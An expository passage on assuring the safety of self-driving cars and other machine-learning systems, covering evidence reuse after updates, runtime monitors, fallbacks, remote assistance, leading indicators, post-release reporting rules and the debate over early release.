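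Old evidence can lose much of its value even if only the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. In their example, 14% of situations in the colder months are difficult, and 9% in the warmer ones. They use this difference to support 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one.

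Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

The best reason to count the previous version's hours toward an update would be proof that the change can't affect the function in question. For example, engineers may be able to prove that a new music player can't send commands to the brakes.

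If the driving software itself has changed, engineers can replay recorded drives through both versions and examine every difference. If they replay 1 million hours and find none, they can be 95% confident that the versions differ in fewer than 3 situations per million hours, provided that the recordings represent future use. But when the versions disagree, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Salako and Muhammad note a similar problem when a monitor brakes and nothing bad follows, since the safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate the alternative, and the result depends on the simulation.

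An update to the driving software calls for new evidence even if the car has a separate monitor whose own code is unchanged. Bishop and colleagues warn that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it protects. Suppose the old driving software makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million hours and the monitor catches 99 of them. An update removes 90 of the mistakes, all of a kind that the monitor would have caught. The monitor now catches nine of the remaining ten, so the car is no safer than before because one mistake is still missed.

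### Operating limits and fallback

A narrow operational design domain keeps a system away from untested situations, but only if something enforces it. Pilots are expected to avoid extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to enforce its own limits, including when a sudden downpour puts it outside them mid-trip.

Recognizing an unfamiliar situation is harder still. If the training data include too few people in yellow clothing, the software may not recognize a construction worker in yellow as a person, so it may not slow down or ask for help. A more sensitive detector would catch more of these cases but also raise more false alarms. For example, if a car meets an unfamiliar situation once in 1,000 hours and its detector gives a false alarm once in 10 hours, about 99% of the alarms are false. Stopping at every alarm would create a new hazard.

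A car's usual fallback, stopping or pulling over, can itself go wrong. In one incident that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but also struck them. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging them underneath. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, some caused by cars that had stopped where they were. None of the 74 definitely harmed anyone.

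Koopman and Widen suggest simple constraints that don't depend on the car's own estimate of the risk. For example, the car could leave the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its lights on is nearby, and avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck. Other systems need different fallbacks, because an airliner can't stop in the air and an infusion pump that switches itself off may deprive a patient of a drug.

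### Help from remote staff

Koopman argues that remote assistance can make unusual situations acceptably safe for robotaxis under four conditions:

1. The car knows when to ask. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in exactly the situations where they need help.
2. The remote assistant understands the situation. This may require seeing what happened before the request, such as whether the car passed a "road closed" sign.
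3. The assistant has enough time and control to resolve the problem. Understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may prevent the assistant from moving the car.
4. The company keeps dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training, qualification and monitoring, since the car often can't detect them.

A failure at any point can defeat the whole arrangement. Suppose that the car asks for help in 95% of the situations that need it, the assistant understands 98% of those, has enough time and control in 98%, and gives the right answer in 99%:

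0.95 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 90%

In this example, 9.7% of situations still go wrong. Perfect answers from the assistants would reduce this only to 8.8%, but if the car requested help in 99% of cases, it would fall to 5.9%. A company that tests only its assistants would miss the largest weakness, which is that the car doesn't request help often enough. The San Francisco power outage showed that staffing also matters.

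### Warnings before anyone is hurt

Accidents and injuries are lagging indicators, because they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses or human drivers taking over from the software, may reveal a problem earlier. Suppose a fault causes one crash in 10 million hours, and 100 near misses for every crash. On average, the fleet of 10,000 units would have its first near miss after 29 hours and its first crash after four months.

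Bishop and colleagues note that it is difficult to know how a leading indicator relates to actual accidents. If an update halves the number of near misses but triples the share that end in a crash, the indicator improves while crashes increase by half. A manufacturer therefore has to recheck the relationship after each major change.

An indicator can also measure whether a particular safeguard works. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that uses machine learning to taxi, with a safeguard that disconnects the machine learning if the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. The safeguard passes if it fails no more than twice in at least ten taxi operations. Passing would be weak evidence on its own, because a safeguard that failed half the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing a test of ten operations.

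Operators may later get used to letting the aircraft stray further before disconnecting the software. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* recommends keeping the indicator's original limit, so that the relaxed practice counts as a failure. In one of its examples, the updated risk estimate exceeds the target even though perhaps nobody has seen any harm.

Assessors need records that distinguish between types of mistake. Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a car's monitor, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only the total of four mistakes, an assessor could not tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that even seemingly cautious ways of using such incomplete records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

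### What the rules require after release

Most reporting rules focus on harm that has already happened. In the United States, NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles, as amended in 2025, covers crashes in which the automated driving system was on at any time within 30 seconds before the crash. Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, within five days, and many lesser ones monthly. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash.

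UN Regulation No. 157 has a broader requirement for systems that keep a car in its lane without constant attention from the driver. Manufacturers must monitor safety-related incidents in service, have a process for correcting the weaknesses they find, and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout each system's lifetime, following a written plan. In general, they must report a serious incident within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These duties don't apply yet. An amending law moved the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Cars and aircraft are largely exempt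 from the Act's direct requirements because the EU approves them under separate rules.

US rules for medical devices are better suited to finding rare failures early. A manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The deadline is five working days when urgent action is needed to prevent a serious risk to public health. A similar rule for robotaxis could have required Waymo to report every time one of its cars passed a stopped school bus, whether or not a child was hurt.

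### Releasing early

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, makes the best-known case against waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars. It compares releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the modeled futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. Slightly safer cars prevent deaths that would occur during the wait, and experience on the road may help developers improve them sooner.

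The argument depends on the cars being safer, which is hard to know at release. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 10% improvement would take between 11 billion and 215 billion miles of driving.

Suppose self-driving cars did a tenth of US driving, which totals roughly 3 trillion miles a year. At the 2013 death rate, they would prevent about 330 deaths a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers and cause about 330 more if they were 10% more dangerous. Limiting them to 1% of driving would reduce the extra deaths from more dangerous cars to about 33 a year. It would also make the danger harder to notice, since human drivers would cause about 330 deaths over the same distance, and that number would typically vary by about 18 through chance alone.

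Another objection is that pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, unlike robotaxi passengers, never agreed to take part in a test. Koopman and Widen expect that many people would find a technology unacceptable if it halved total road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed. They also report that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 incidents were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with many emergency calls.

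Supporters of early release can reply that pedestrians don't consent to the risk from human drivers either, and that some of them will die if safer cars arrive late. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't give a company the right to decide for everyone else, especially when it earns the profits and strangers bear part of the risk. A public authority is better placed to make that decision, and it could require the company to show that no group of road users will be worse off. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing this for road users as a whole would take 275 million miles without a death. If one road death in six is a pedestrian, showing it for pedestrians would take about 1.65 billion miles without a pedestrian death.
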